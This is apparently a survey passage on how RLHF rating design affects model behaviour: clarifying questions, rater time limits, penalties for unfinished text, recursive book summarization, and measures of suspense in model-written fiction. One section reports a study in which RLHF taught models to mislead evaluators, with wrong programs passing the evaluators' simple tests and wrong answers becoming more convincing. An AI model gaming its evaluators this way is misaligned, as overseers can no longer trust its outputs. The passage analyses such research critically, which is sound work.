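The best human evidence comes from people who rated the exchange after it ended. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. The assistant asked half the participants two questions before making a recommendation. It asked the others nothing, and the researchers picked at random between the options that the questions would have covered.

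People who got questions from the assistant rated their satisfaction at 5.3 out of 7, against 4.9 for those who didn't, and they felt better understood. They generally didn't find the questions much extra effort. They asked for changes based on personal preference in 11 percent of cases, compared with 19 percent when the assistant had guessed instead of asking. These results don't show how people would have scored a question before seeing what it led to, as raters in ordinary RLHF have to do.

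The questions also made people less careful. Each participant received three recommendations, two of which contained a planted error that broke a stated requirement, such as a lock that would arrive after the deadline. Participants who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52 percent of the faulty recommendations unchanged, while the others accepted 39 percent. Acceptance rose to 60 percent when the error concerned something the assistant had asked about.

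This casts doubt on whether rating whole conversations would solve the problem. It could stop raters from undervaluing questions, but a model trained on satisfaction at the end of a conversation might learn to ask questions because they reassure people, whether or not the answers improve the result.

### Changing how raters judge

Raters might also learn to look further ahead. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to push people towards judging by partial return or by regret, using a delivery game like the one described earlier. They tried three interventions:

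- **Showing the numbers.** The interface displayed each segment's partial return or regret, without telling people to use it. This is only possible when the designers already know the true rewards.
- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised using it to choose between segments.
- **Rewording the question.** Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", participants saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

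In another experiment, participants trained on the delivery game and then judged a different game, in which a spaceship tries to reach Earth.

| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Showing the numbers | 39 to 43 | Clear | Clear |
| Training, same game | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Training, new game | 10 | Clear | None |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Small | Not statistically significant |

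Training in partial return carried over to the new game, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate and the people who had learned it reported more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained participants in the new game already fitted the regret formula better than the people trained in partial return fitted theirs. Yet the algorithm still learned better rewards from the regret-trained group than from the untrained one, so the training may have helped in a way the main measure did not capture.

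Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with an element of chance, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people focus on expected results. The clearest shift was towards regret, which they had meant to encourage with a different question.

The groups were small and the tasks were games, so the results don't support firm conclusions about chatbots. Still, it seems easier to make raters short-sighted than far-sighted. If this holds for text, guidelines that tell raters to judge only the current reply could do real harm, while asking them to think ahead might achieve little. Showing raters what happened next avoids teaching them a formula.

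### Time limits

Raters in a hurry may have to judge by appearances. In the study usually cited on this point, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write short programs. People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF. For the stories, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct and could consult a passage of about 5,000 tokens. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether the code worked, and they could run their own tests.

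RLHF made the outputs more convincing but barely more correct. Approval rose by 6 to 9 percentage points for the story answers and by 14 points for the programs. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs.

| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot comparisons | 46.7% | 70.2% |
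| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programming results are the closest match to premature closure. Wen and colleagues noticed that people checked a program with only two or three simple tests, and so rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests available. After training, the model's wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Its code was also harder to read, so the evaluators had to rely more on those tests.

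These results don't show the effect of time pressure, because Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit and applied it only to the final evaluation. The first reward model in the table was trained on judgments people made without a time limit, and the acceptance of wrong answers still rose by 24 points. To isolate the effect of time, researchers would need to give raters different limits on the same replies, then train a separate model on each set of judgments.

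Whether the training was realistic is also disputed. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), published on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that the story model received only about the first 480 tokens of each story. They asked GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86 to 88 percent lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

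Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then reran the setting that used general chatbot comparisons. They used a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50 percent in the original experiment. Wen and colleagues replied that limiting the information was part of the design, since human judges in earlier work hadn't seen whole stories either. The ICLR Blogposts reanalysis points out that those judges had other aids, and that the original paper never mentioned the restriction.

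The criticism of the setup is convincing, and it makes the original result much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF. The rerun also suggests that what the judge can see matters a great deal. With the newer model and the old shortened inputs, accuracy hardly improved, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Restoring the full stories produced the large gain, but the model and the judge got them at the same time, so the gain could have come from either change. The reanalysis also found that about a third of the programming problem descriptions were cut short, but it did not repeat the training on those problems. It did not repeat the human study either, so it is unknown whether people would still accept more wrong answers from the retrained model.

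## Summarization training and the penalty for unfinished text

Training code can also push a model towards ending its text, whatever its judges prefer. The simplest example is a rule from OpenAI's early work on summarization that gives a fixed low score to any text the model has not finished.

A language model ends a text by producing an end-of-sequence token, a special marker at which the software stops. It first learns to do this by imitating example texts, which all end with the token. Developers fill short examples up to a common length with padding, which training ignores. Many of them use the end-of-sequence token as padding, and this small coding choice makes training ignore the real end tokens too. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) warn in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* that a model trained this way often never stops writing.

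### How the penalty works

Huang and colleagues were reproducing an OpenAI experiment from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which used RLHF to train models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens.

The reward model produces a number at every token of a text, but its training uses only the number at the end token. The other numbers have no defined meaning and are nearly always negative. In one summary from the reproduction, the number was −1.83 after the last word, 0.24 after the question mark and 0.65 at the end token. A summary without an end token therefore has no valid score, and the code has to supply one. Huang and colleagues describe the likely procedure:

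1. The model generates exactly 48 tokens and keeps going even if it produces an end token on the way.
2. The code cuts the text at the first end token and discards the rest.
3. The reward model scores what remains, using the number at the end token.
4. If the 48 tokens contain no end token, the code replaces the score with −1.

The evidence that OpenAI penalized unfinished summaries is indirect. Its released model always finished its summaries within the limit, and an earlier OpenAI project had used the same penalty. The reproduction allowed 53 tokens instead of OpenAI's 48 because its models divide text into tokens differently.

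The earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), trained GPT-2 to summarize articles and continue passages of fiction. The code cut summaries at a line break between tokens 55 and 75, and fiction at a period between tokens 16 and 24. Text without such a break got a score of −1. Ziegler and colleagues called the period a crude stand-in for the end of a sentence and used it to make the raters' work somewhat easier. The penalty therefore came indirectly from the decision to show raters short, complete pieces, although no rater chose to punish unfinished ones. For fiction, the rule only required a passage to reach the end of a sentence, not the end of the story.

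### When the better summary loses

Suppose a Reddit user writes a long post about a dispute with a landlord, and the model produces two summaries. The first reads, "Landlord kept my deposit. What can I do?" The second reaches the 48-token limit mid-sentence: "Landlord kept my $900 deposit, citing stains that were there when I moved in. I have dated photos, but he ignores my emails and the small claims deadline is next week. Should I sue now or send one last formal". It is missing only "letter", a question mark and the end token.

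| Summary | Score if allowed to finish | Reward used in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short, finished | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Detailed, cut off | 1.5 | −1 |

With these invented scores, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the detailed summary a 79 percent chance of winning a comparison if it is complete. Training on the raters' preference alone, with β at 0.2, would shift the odds from even to about 665 to 1 in its favor. Adding the penalty for unfinished text makes the odds about 400 to 1 in favor of the short summary.

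The model can also learn to write a detailed summary that fits the limit, perhaps by leaving out the photos. But if it can't predict exactly how long a sentence will be, the penalty still makes it leave a margin. If a summary scores 1.2, one more detail would raise the score to 1.5, and running over the limit would reduce it to −1, then the detail is worth adding only if the chance of running over is below 12 percent. For a poor summary that scores −0.5, the same improvement of 0.3 would justify a risk of up to 37.5 percent. The pressure to stop early is therefore strongest for the best summaries, because running over lowers their scores the most.

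The incentive reverses when a finished text would score below −1. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a reward model gave −3.4 to a finished summary by a model trained only on imitation, and −1.7 to the summary the Reddit user had written. Under a −1 rule, a model that could score no higher than these would get a better reward by never ending its text. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards so that those for the starting model's texts had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one text in six would fall below −1.

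The penalty did not make summaries shorter overall. Stiennon and colleagues found that their models learned to write longer summaries within the limit, and length explained about a third of the largest model's advantage over imitation. One likely reason is that the reward model preferred length more strongly than people did. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76 percent of the time and the reward model only 63 percent. Huang and colleagues' trained models also wrote more than the ones they started from. But when Huang and colleagues rescaled the rewards within each batch, the models wrote shorter summaries, although the comparisons behind the rewards had not changed.

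These opposing pressures led the models to use more of the available space and then stop. That is sensible for this task, because Stiennon and colleagues had defined a good summary as one of fewer than 48 tokens. The rule also doesn't require a text to resolve anything. Both summaries of the landlord dispute end on an open question, and either would be acceptable if it ended in time.

### Cut-off outputs in recent training

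Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and agent tasks raises the same difficulty with much larger limits, of thousands or tens of thousands of tokens. Some developers still use a fixed penalty for running out of tokens. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to use tools safely. An agent that reaches its stop condition gets a checklist score between −1 and 1, minus 0.6 if its final response contains no reasoning. An agent that runs out of tokens gets −0.5, because the checklist isn't reliable for incomplete runs.

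Apart from special penalties for breaking strict rules, the checklist score is twice the weighted share of criteria met, minus 1. A finished run that meets a quarter of the criteria therefore scores −0.5, the same as an unfinished one. An agent that expects a lower score than that gains by running out of tokens, while one that would have earned a perfect score loses 1.5. Loye and colleagues also tested a simpler reward that gives 0 to both failed and unfinished runs, so an agent that is going to fail has no reason to prefer either outcome. Their benchmarks cover safety and tool use but not when agents stop, so these incentives are predictions from the formulas.

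*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system for reasoning models, argues that a fixed penalty punishes sound reasoning just for being long. Its first alternative, overlong filtering, leaves cut-off outputs out of the loss, so training neither rewards nor punishes them. Its second, soft overlong punishment, takes away more reward the further an output runs past a set length.

The two methods have opposite effects on output length. *VL Norm* (2025) compared them on a number puzzle with a small model. Filtering produced the longest outputs and soft punishment the shortest, and neither helped performance. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found that in coding models, leaving out more of the cut-off outputs made length grow faster and settle closer to the limit. Leaving out 30 percent of them sped up growth about as much as leaving out all of them.

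*EasyPPO* (2026) explains why filtering out unfinished outputs can teach a model not to stop at all. Many training algorithms use a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward for each request. Training makes an output more likely if its reward is higher than the critic predicted. Suppose 40 percent of outputs finish and get an average reward of 0.8, while the rest run out of tokens and get 0. A critic trained on all outputs predicts 0.32, so a typical finished output exceeds the prediction by 0.48 and finishing becomes more common. A critic trained only on finished outputs predicts 0.8, so a typical finished output just matches the prediction and the model isn't rewarded for finishing.

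The *EasyPPO* experiments tested excluding outputs that were cut off at the length limit. Excluding them from both the critic's training and the model's updates raised the reward among finished outputs, but eventually almost every output reached the limit. Excluding them only from the model's updates was the most stable and gave the best overall results.

Whether penalizing unfinished text does harm depends on why the text was cut off. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, found that filtering out cut-off outputs helped most with a limit of 8,000 tokens. With higher limits, the outputs that still got cut off were mostly unproductive, and many repeated themselves without ever ending. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Filtering helped in the first stage of training, at 8,000 tokens, because penalties there fell on too many outputs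 that only needed more room. In the last stage, at 32,000 tokens, penalizing cut-off outputs worked better, and the resulting model wrote more concisely and still did better, particularly on coding. A penalty for unfinished text can therefore improve a model's work if the limit is generous.

A low limit on run length may cause trouble for agents however the code treats unfinished runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which many good attempts were long and regularly hit the limit. Leaving them out removed most of the data, and the reward stopped improving until the developers raised the limit. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports a test of a rule from another project on software agents, which gave zero reward to runs cut off by limits on context, time or turns and left them out of the loss. The reward fell steadily and training collapsed. With a different reward design, the agents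 took more turns and kept improving.

Several of these experiments changed only how the code treated cut-off outputs and kept the same check on the answers, so they show that training code can change how long a model continues even without preference comparisons. However, they measured length and success, not whether a model stopped with useful work still to do. A penalty for unfinished text also matters only when outputs come near the length limit. A 300-token reply is far below a limit of 8,000, and a clarifying question is shorter still. The penalty might therefore explain why an agent hurries the end of a long task, but not why a chatbot guesses instead of asking.

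### Summarizing whole books

Summarizing a novel can be split into many short tasks, so it can show what happens when raters judge only the pieces. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues took this approach at OpenAI in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), using versions of GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time.

Their software split each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, and the model summarized each passage. The software then joined 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarized the result. This continued, usually for three rounds after the first, until one summary of the book remained. At each step the model also saw as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit.

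Raters compared summaries of one piece at a time. They judged each summary only against the text the model had just received, which above the lowest level meant other summaries rather than the book itself. To keep length from deciding the comparison, they considered how well each summary used its length. The method saved much time, since reading a whole book took a rater more than 12 hours on average and writing a summary took another hour, over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks.

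The training horizon was as short as the rated span. Reinforcement learning treated each piece as a separate episode and carried no reward from one to another. If a passage summary left out a clue and so spoiled the summary of the book, the reward for the passage summary did not drop.

To test their models, Wu and colleagues took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's on a seven-point scale. Just over 5 percent of the best large model's summaries got a 6, and just over 15 percent got a 5. On average, the models scored much lower than people.

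The model summaries contained many of the important events but often read like a list of them. Wu and colleagues suggest that the method could miss early details that become important only later, as in a mystery, or a resentment that builds through hints too small for any chapter summary. In one case, the model was given only a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks the heroine for her hand. It summarized this as a marriage proposal, though the rest of the chapter makes clear that it is an invitation to dance.

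This mistake is the closest the experiment comes to premature closure, since the model settled a question it could have left open. The raters' guidelines allowed uncertain points to be marked with a word such as "maybe" in square brackets. But the short rated span may not have caused the mistake. The model had not seen the rest of the chapter either, and a rater who had seen it could only have taught the model to be more cautious in general. As in the dispute over shortened stories, the model and its judge had the same restriction, so the result can't separate the effect of restricting one from the effect of restricting the other.

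Wu and colleagues compared training on a small part of the process with training on all of it. One version learned only from the opening passages of each book and the first summary that combined them. The other also learned from later passages and higher levels, up to the summary of the whole book. Readers rated the two versions' summaries of whole books about equally. In a separate test, another model used the summaries to answer questions about stories, and the first version did slightly better. The last large model trained on the full process was noticeably worse than the one before it.

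Wu and colleagues could not explain the decline and did not rule out chance or a bug, but they had some plausible reasons for the lack of improvement. Raters agreed less with each other when working from incoherent summaries, so comparisons at the higher levels were less reliable. The full process also devoted only about a third of its training tasks to original passages, although these make up most of the work when the model summarizes a book.

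Neither version learned from judgments of a summary against the whole book, so the tie does not show that judging pieces is as good as judging wholes. Even at the top level, raters saw only the summaries one level down. Wu and colleagues would have liked raters to compare each summary with the original text, which might have stopped errors from accumulating. They decided against it because their models could read only a little text at once and because it would have complicated the software and the raters' work.

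Current models can read an entire novel in one pass, so researchers could now give the model the whole book and vary only how much of it the raters take into account. This would be a good test of whether judging in pieces makes summaries less coherent. The results would still be weak evidence about open-ended work, because a summary is supposed to be short and resolve questions. For example, a summary of a murder mystery should name the murderer as early as possible, even though the novel itself should delay the reveal.

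## Measurements of fiction: when stories give away their endings

A mystery depends on readers not knowing who did it until late in the book. If judging replies one at a time teaches models to close too early, their stories should give away their endings sooner than stories by people do. Several research groups have looked for this, mostly by comparing models with published authors. A few have also compared versions of the same model from different stages of training, which is more useful for working out the cause.

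### Guessing the ending 100 times

Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, measured the tension in a story by how hard it is to guess the ending. Their metric, 100-Endings, has four steps:

1. Software splits the story into sentences and tests it after nearly every one, starting once 10 percent of the text has gone by.
2. At each point, a language model (Qwen3-32B) reads the story so far and predicts the ending in two or three sentences. It makes 100 separate predictions, at a setting that makes them vary widely.
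3. A smaller model (Qwen3-8B) compares each prediction with the real remainder of the story and decides whether it matches.
4. The share of predictions that don't match is the no-rate at that point.

The mean no-rate is the average over all points in the story, and the late no-rate is the average over points in the last 20 percent of the text. Sui and colleagues also measured how much tension remains after a peak. If the no-rate reaches 0.8 and then drops to 0.4 within the next ten points, the story has retained 50 percent of that peak.

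In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", a man walks a woman home through the snow and goes up to see her apartment. With 91 percent of the story told, 45 of the 100 predictions were still wrong, including one in which he pulls her to him.

Sui and colleagues ran the test on stories of 500 to 5,000 words from four sources. The model-written stories came from the top ten models on EQ-Bench, a creative writing leaderboard, each given the same 32 prompts.

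| Source of stories | Number | Mean no-rate | Late no-rate | Peak retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The New Yorker* | 261 | 0.765 | 0.607 | 52% |
| Amateurs in guided workshops | 100 | 0.693 | 0.311 | 39% |
| Amateurs on a free website | 100 | 0.656 | 0.375 | 35% |
| Top ten models | 320 | 0.630 | 0.215 | 23% |

The difference in the mean is modest, but the difference late in the story is large. At that point the predictor was wrong about *New Yorker* endings 61 percent of the time and about the models' endings only 22 percent of the time. The amateurs' late scores were closer to the models' than to the professionals', so much of the gap is between *New Yorker* authors and everyone else.

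The late no-rate also differed a lot between models. It was 0.137 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.329 for GPT-5.2, about as high as for the amateurs. It's hard to explain this difference by something commercial chatbots share, such as training on judgments of single replies. Both models are now several versions old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

Length explains little of the gap. The *New Yorker* stories averaged about 3,400 words and the models' stories about 1,400. Adjusting for length only reduced the difference in mean no-rate from 0.135 to between 0.10 and 0.12. When Sui and colleagues sorted the stories into four groups by length, the *New Yorker* stories had the highest late no-rate in every group and the models' stories had the lowest.

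A story can have a low no-rate without closing prematurely. A story with an open ending will score low if the openness is easy to foresee. A detective story can score high even if it explains everything on the last page. "The Fellow", a surreal *New Yorker* story by Joy Williams in which a dog begins to speak, had a mean no-rate of 0.403, well below the average for the models, because it has very little plot. Averages over many stories are therefore more informative than any single story's score.

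The measurement also risks being circular, because the predictor is itself a language model. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found that stories by different models resemble each other much more than they resemble stories by people. Qwen may therefore guess the ending of a Claude story partly because it would have written the same ending. Sui and colleagues used Qwen models only for measurement, but Qwen could still share habits with the models that wrote the stories. Asking people to predict the endings would be a better check.

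### Checks with human readers

Sui and colleagues did ask people two related questions. First, five humanities scholars rated how well each of six stories sustained its tension, on a scale from 1 to 5. Stories with a higher no-rate tended to get higher ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.66. But this is weak evidence, because there were only six stories and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.50 to 1.00.

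For individual stories, the connection between no-rates and reader ratings can be loose. Two stories with nearly identical mean no-rates, 0.865 and 0.858, got average ratings of 2.6 and 4.8. Another story had a late no-rate of 0.009, meaning that the predictor could almost always tell how it would end, yet readers rated it above two stories with late no-rates of about 0.35. The readers mostly agreed with each other, so careless rating probably doesn't explain these results. Models wrote all six stories, so the ratings can't confirm the gap between models and *The New Yorker* either.

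Second, three of the scholars judged whether 600 predicted endings matched the real ones. Two people judging the same prediction agreed 70.5 percent of the time. When they agreed, the judging model gave the same answer 68.3 percent of the time, which seems acceptable for such a subjective task. However, the model did worst in the last third of the stories, where people agreed with each other most. The late no-rate, which shows the largest gap, is therefore less reliable than the mean.

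Part of the disagreement may come from the instructions. People had to reject a prediction unless the specific event happened, while the model's instructions allowed it to accept similar types of events or a matching emotional arc. Among the predictions on which the two people agreed, the model accepted 88 that they had rejected and rejected 46 that they had accepted.

The same lenient judge scored every source of stories, so leniency alone can't produce a gap between 0.607 and 0.215. Nobody has checked the judge's verdicts on human-written fiction, so it may be more lenient towards predictions about the models' stories, but that bias would have to be very large to account for the whole gap.

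### An AI judge that prefers the models' stories

The EQ-Bench leaderboard gives a different ranking. Claude Sonnet 4 scores each story on 22 criteria, such as prose quality and emotional complexity, and the results are combined into a score out of 100. GPT-5.2 got 83.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 82.0, compared with 78.6 for *The New Yorker*, 60.9 for the workshop stories and 45.8 for the stories from the free website. The judge can therefore distinguish professional from amateur writing, but it still ranks the models above both.

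None of the criteria directly measures tension. Eight measure something close to it, including reader engagement and a penalty for being unsurprising, but GPT-5.2's stories outscore those from *The New Yorker* on these too, by 83.9 to 78.4 for stories of similar length. Sui and colleagues conclude that the rubric rewards fluent prose, complete structure and following the prompt, which models already do well.

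Sui and colleagues also argue that a story written in one go is unlikely to beat fiction that professionals revise for months. Their reasoning could be called circular, since they reject EQ-Bench and trust 100-Endings largely because of where each ranks *The New Yorker*. But they can point to several earlier studies in which human readers also judged models worse at fiction than skilled writers.

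A judge like this could reinforce tidy endings if developers used it in training. Suppose a model writes two equally well-written versions of a story about money missing from a shop. In one, the narrator reveals the thief halfway through, and in the other, on the last page. The judge has no criterion that rewards holding information back, so it scores the first version slightly higher for clarity. If the gap is 0.3 on the scale used in training, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the early reveal only a 57 percent chance of winning a comparison, but training with β at 0.2 would still turn even odds into about 4.5 to 1 in its favor.

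This is only a possible mechanism. There is no sign that developers have trained models on the EQ-Bench rubric, and the mechanism would work only if the judge at least slightly preferred early reveals. Researchers could test for that preference by giving the judge pairs of stories that differ only in when they reveal something. Many reward models prefer structured replies, which suggests that the judge might prefer early reveals.

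Rating a longer span wouldn't fix this, because the judge already reads the whole story. That may even be part of the problem, since a judge who knows the ending has to reconstruct what it was like not to know it. 100-Endings instead checks what a reader could have guessed at each point. To reward suspense, a judge may need to record its expectations while reading as well as give a verdict at the end.

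### Early climaxes and tidy plots

Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) found similar signs of early resolution in GPT-4's writing in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* They took Wikipedia synopses of recent films and had GPT-4 write its own from the same genres, disguised titles and opening situations. Sixteen people with a background in English or story analysis then located five turning points in each of 440 synopses, which averaged about 700 words.

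The first three turning points, up to the moment when the characters can't turn back, came at about the same places in GPT-4's synopses as in the human ones. GPT-4's last two, the major setback and the climax, came too early. The climax in this scheme includes the resolution of the main conflict, so an early climax is fairly close to premature closure. The main characters' emotions were also less intense than in the human synopses, and the difference grew in the second half.

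GPT-4 also wrote fewer unhappy endings than people did. Plots in which the main character's fortunes steadily decline made up 14.6 percent of the human synopses and 1.3 percent of GPT-4's. Tian and colleagues mention RLHF as a possible reason, because it may push models towards positive and helpful language. If they are right, the cause is a preference for cheerful text, which raters could have no matter how far ahead they look.

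Later models write much longer stories, but their plots are still tidy. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) used one model to infer a prompt for each of 10,272 published short stories, then had five other models write new stories from those prompts. The full set had 61,608 stories, averaging about 4,750 words. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five, then answered 304 questions about how each story worked, including the stories it had written. Its answers agreed well with people's on a small sample.

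| Feature | Human authors | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Main character's choices resolve the plot | 46% | 69% |
| Story resolves through understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |

Human authors also left more endings ambiguous and jumped around more in time, often to delay a revelation. A story with no subplots has fewer open questions at any moment, which may be one reason model endings are easy to predict.

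The five models differed in ways that partly match the 100-Endings results. Gemini wrote the tidiest endings, with long wind-downs after the climax. Claude's events escalated least, and it tended to add epilogues. GPT subverted expectations more often than the other models and left reconciliations ambiguous, which fits the higher late no-rate that Sui and colleagues found for an earlier GPT model. An epilogue lengthens a story but resolves what the ending left open, so word count is a poor measure of closure in fiction too.

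Russell and colleagues compared the models with published authors, who differ from chatbots in skill and time to revise, and whose work editors had selected. The comparison is good evidence that models write tidy stories, but we can't tell from it whether preference training is the cause.

### The same model before and after preference training

The best evidence on that question comes from OLMo, an open model whose developers publish a version from each stage of training. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions with 32 billion parameters: the base model, a version trained to imitate examples, one then trained on preference comparisons, and a final one trained on tasks with automatically checkable answers. The researchers cut off human stories at 40, 60, 80 or 90 percent and had each version continue them five times.

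They first measured how unevenly a story moves between topics. People tend to stay with one subject for several sentences and then jump, while a model may change the subject by a similar amount with each sentence. They also measured how much style varied from one story to the next. The results below are for 3,023 *New Yorker* stories.

| Measure | Human authors | Base | After examples | After comparisons | After checked tasks |
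| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unevenness of topic changes | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Variety of style (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The preference comparison stage accounts for about half of the drop in the stories' unevenness from the base model to the final one. Imitating examples accounts for most of the other half and for most of the loss of stylistic variety, although the researchers also changed how they prompted the model at that stage. Training on checked tasks made almost no difference. Preference comparisons therefore do seem to flatten stories, but the flattening began earlier, when the model was trained to imitate examples.

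The emotional content changed too. A classifier labeled about 20 percent of the sentences in the human continuations as showing conflict, compared with 47 percent for the base model and 7.5 percent for the final model. For surprise and curiosity, the figures were 21, 33 and 13 percent. Neutral sentences rose from 13 percent in the base model to 45 percent in the final one, compared with 29 percent in the human continuations.

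Another possible explanation is that training improved the base model's overexcited writing by toning it down. Li and colleagues reject this, saying that the final model ended up farther from human authors than the base model, but their rounded figures don't support that. The final model is about 12 points from the human level on conflict, compared with 27 for the base model. It is also closer on surprise and equally far away on neutral sentences.

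Li and colleagues also compared base and tuned versions of three other model families, where the case for editing looks stronger. Before tuning, conflict, surprise and curiosity together made up 55 to 68 percent of the models' continuations of *New Yorker* stories. After tuning, they made up 33 to 39 percent, close to the 41 percent for human authors. Tuning made all four families calmer, but only OLMo became far calmer than the human authors.

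These measurements don't show when a story resolves. The changes went in the same direction at all four cuts, including the one where only the last tenth of the story was missing. But a calm final tenth could follow an early resolution or be written in a flat style. Li and colleagues also didn't separate the effects of particular data or reward signals. To test for a short-horizon effect, researchers would have to vary how much of a story the judge sees during the comparison stage.

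A study of predictability gives more mixed results. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026), Sui, who was also lead author on *Spoiler Alert*, had models read human stories and measured how surprising the writer's next sentence was to each model, compared with a sentence the model wrote itself. For base models, the human sentence was a little over twice as surprising. Some gap is expected, because a model tends to assign high probability to its own text.

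Tuning widened this gap in nine of the eleven pairs of base and tuned models that continued *New Yorker* stories. The ratio rose from 2.2 to 3.9 in one small Gemma model and fell slightly in the Llama and Mistral models. Sui puts more weight on a different measure, which corrects for how likely a sentence would be without the earlier story. On that measure, the gap widened in seven pairs, narrowed in three and stayed the same in one. Tuning therefore often makes prose more predictable from word to word, but its effect on how closely the next sentence follows from the story so far is less consistent. Neither measure shows whether the ending is predictable, because a story can have many surprising sentences and still give its ending away.

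### Mode collapse

Tuned models also tend toward mode collapse, which means they keep producing a few outputs where many others would do. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models for 20,000 stories with simple prompts such as "Write a story". Half of the stories contained a lighthouse, and 88 percent contained at least one of 11 words, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara.

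These words are rare in novels and web text. They are also uncommon in the data used to train OLMo after its base stage, where 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained any of them. But they became more common with each stage, appearing in 3.0 percent of the stories used as examples, 8.0 percent of those that won preference comparisons and 10.9 percent of those used for reinforcement learning.

Hamilton and Mimno counted only the winning stories, so their figures don't show whether these words helped a story win. We therefore can't conclude that raters liked lighthouses and that training magnified their preference, the way it magnified the small score gap above. Hamilton and Mimno suspect instead that training steers models towards the safest material and away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories. That would explain the repetition without any bias towards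 finished plots.

People have wrongly blamed RLHF for such habits before. In 2022, a researcher described how text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, kept returning to the same few outcomes, and attributed this to RLHF. In one test, the model repeatedly had the main character leave when the story had barely begun. The explanation circulated for months before credible sources reported that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. The researcher had to withdraw the explanation, though the behavior was real and came from some other training method.

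The essayist Gwern similarly argues in *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?* that RLHF made ChatGPT and GPT-4 dull, and that the models underneath can write much better. Gwern offers no measurements, but usefully points out that a boring story shows only the least a model can do. The results for OLMo partly support the claim about training, although its base model wrote stories with too much conflict and a wildly varying style.

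None of these studies compared a base model's story endings with those of its tuned version. Researchers could do this by having each version of OLMo complete half-finished stories, then running 100-Endings on the results. If the late no-rate fell mainly during the comparison stage, that would implicate preference training much more strongly than any comparison with *The New Yorker*.

### Planning what to withhold

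Models can do better with a plan. Sui and colleagues had a model analyze a well-known story, such as Shirley Jackson's "The Lottery", and list seven key scenes with the technique that makes each one work. The model then adapted the list to a new story idea, noting what each scene should reveal or hold back and how the stakes should rise, and wrote the story from this plan.

| Model | Late no-rate without plan | Late no-rate with plan | Share of gap to *The New Yorker* closed |
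| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.137 | 0.340 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.296 | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.329 | 0.443 | 41% |

The paper's claim of closing roughly half the gap is based on its best result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed about 90 percent of the gap on the mean no-rate. EQ-Bench scores didn't change significantly for any model, so the extra tension didn't seem to worsen anything the rubric measures.

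It is less clear that readers would notice the improvement. In the small sample with human judgments, stories written from a plan had a no-rate 0.02 higher than the others based on the judging model's verdicts, but 0.095 lower when Sui and colleagues estimated it from people's verdicts. They treat this as a caution because it rests on only 20 predictions at each of five points per story. The readers' favorite and least favorite of the six stories were both written from plans.

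If the gains are real, inability can't fully explain the early endings, because the same models held back more once they had a plan. But the plan's structure comes from a published author, so it may supply a skill the model lacks. Sui and colleagues haven't yet tested which part of the process helps. Tian and colleagues also found that explicitly planning turning points made GPT-4's stories about 40 percent more suspenseful and engaging.

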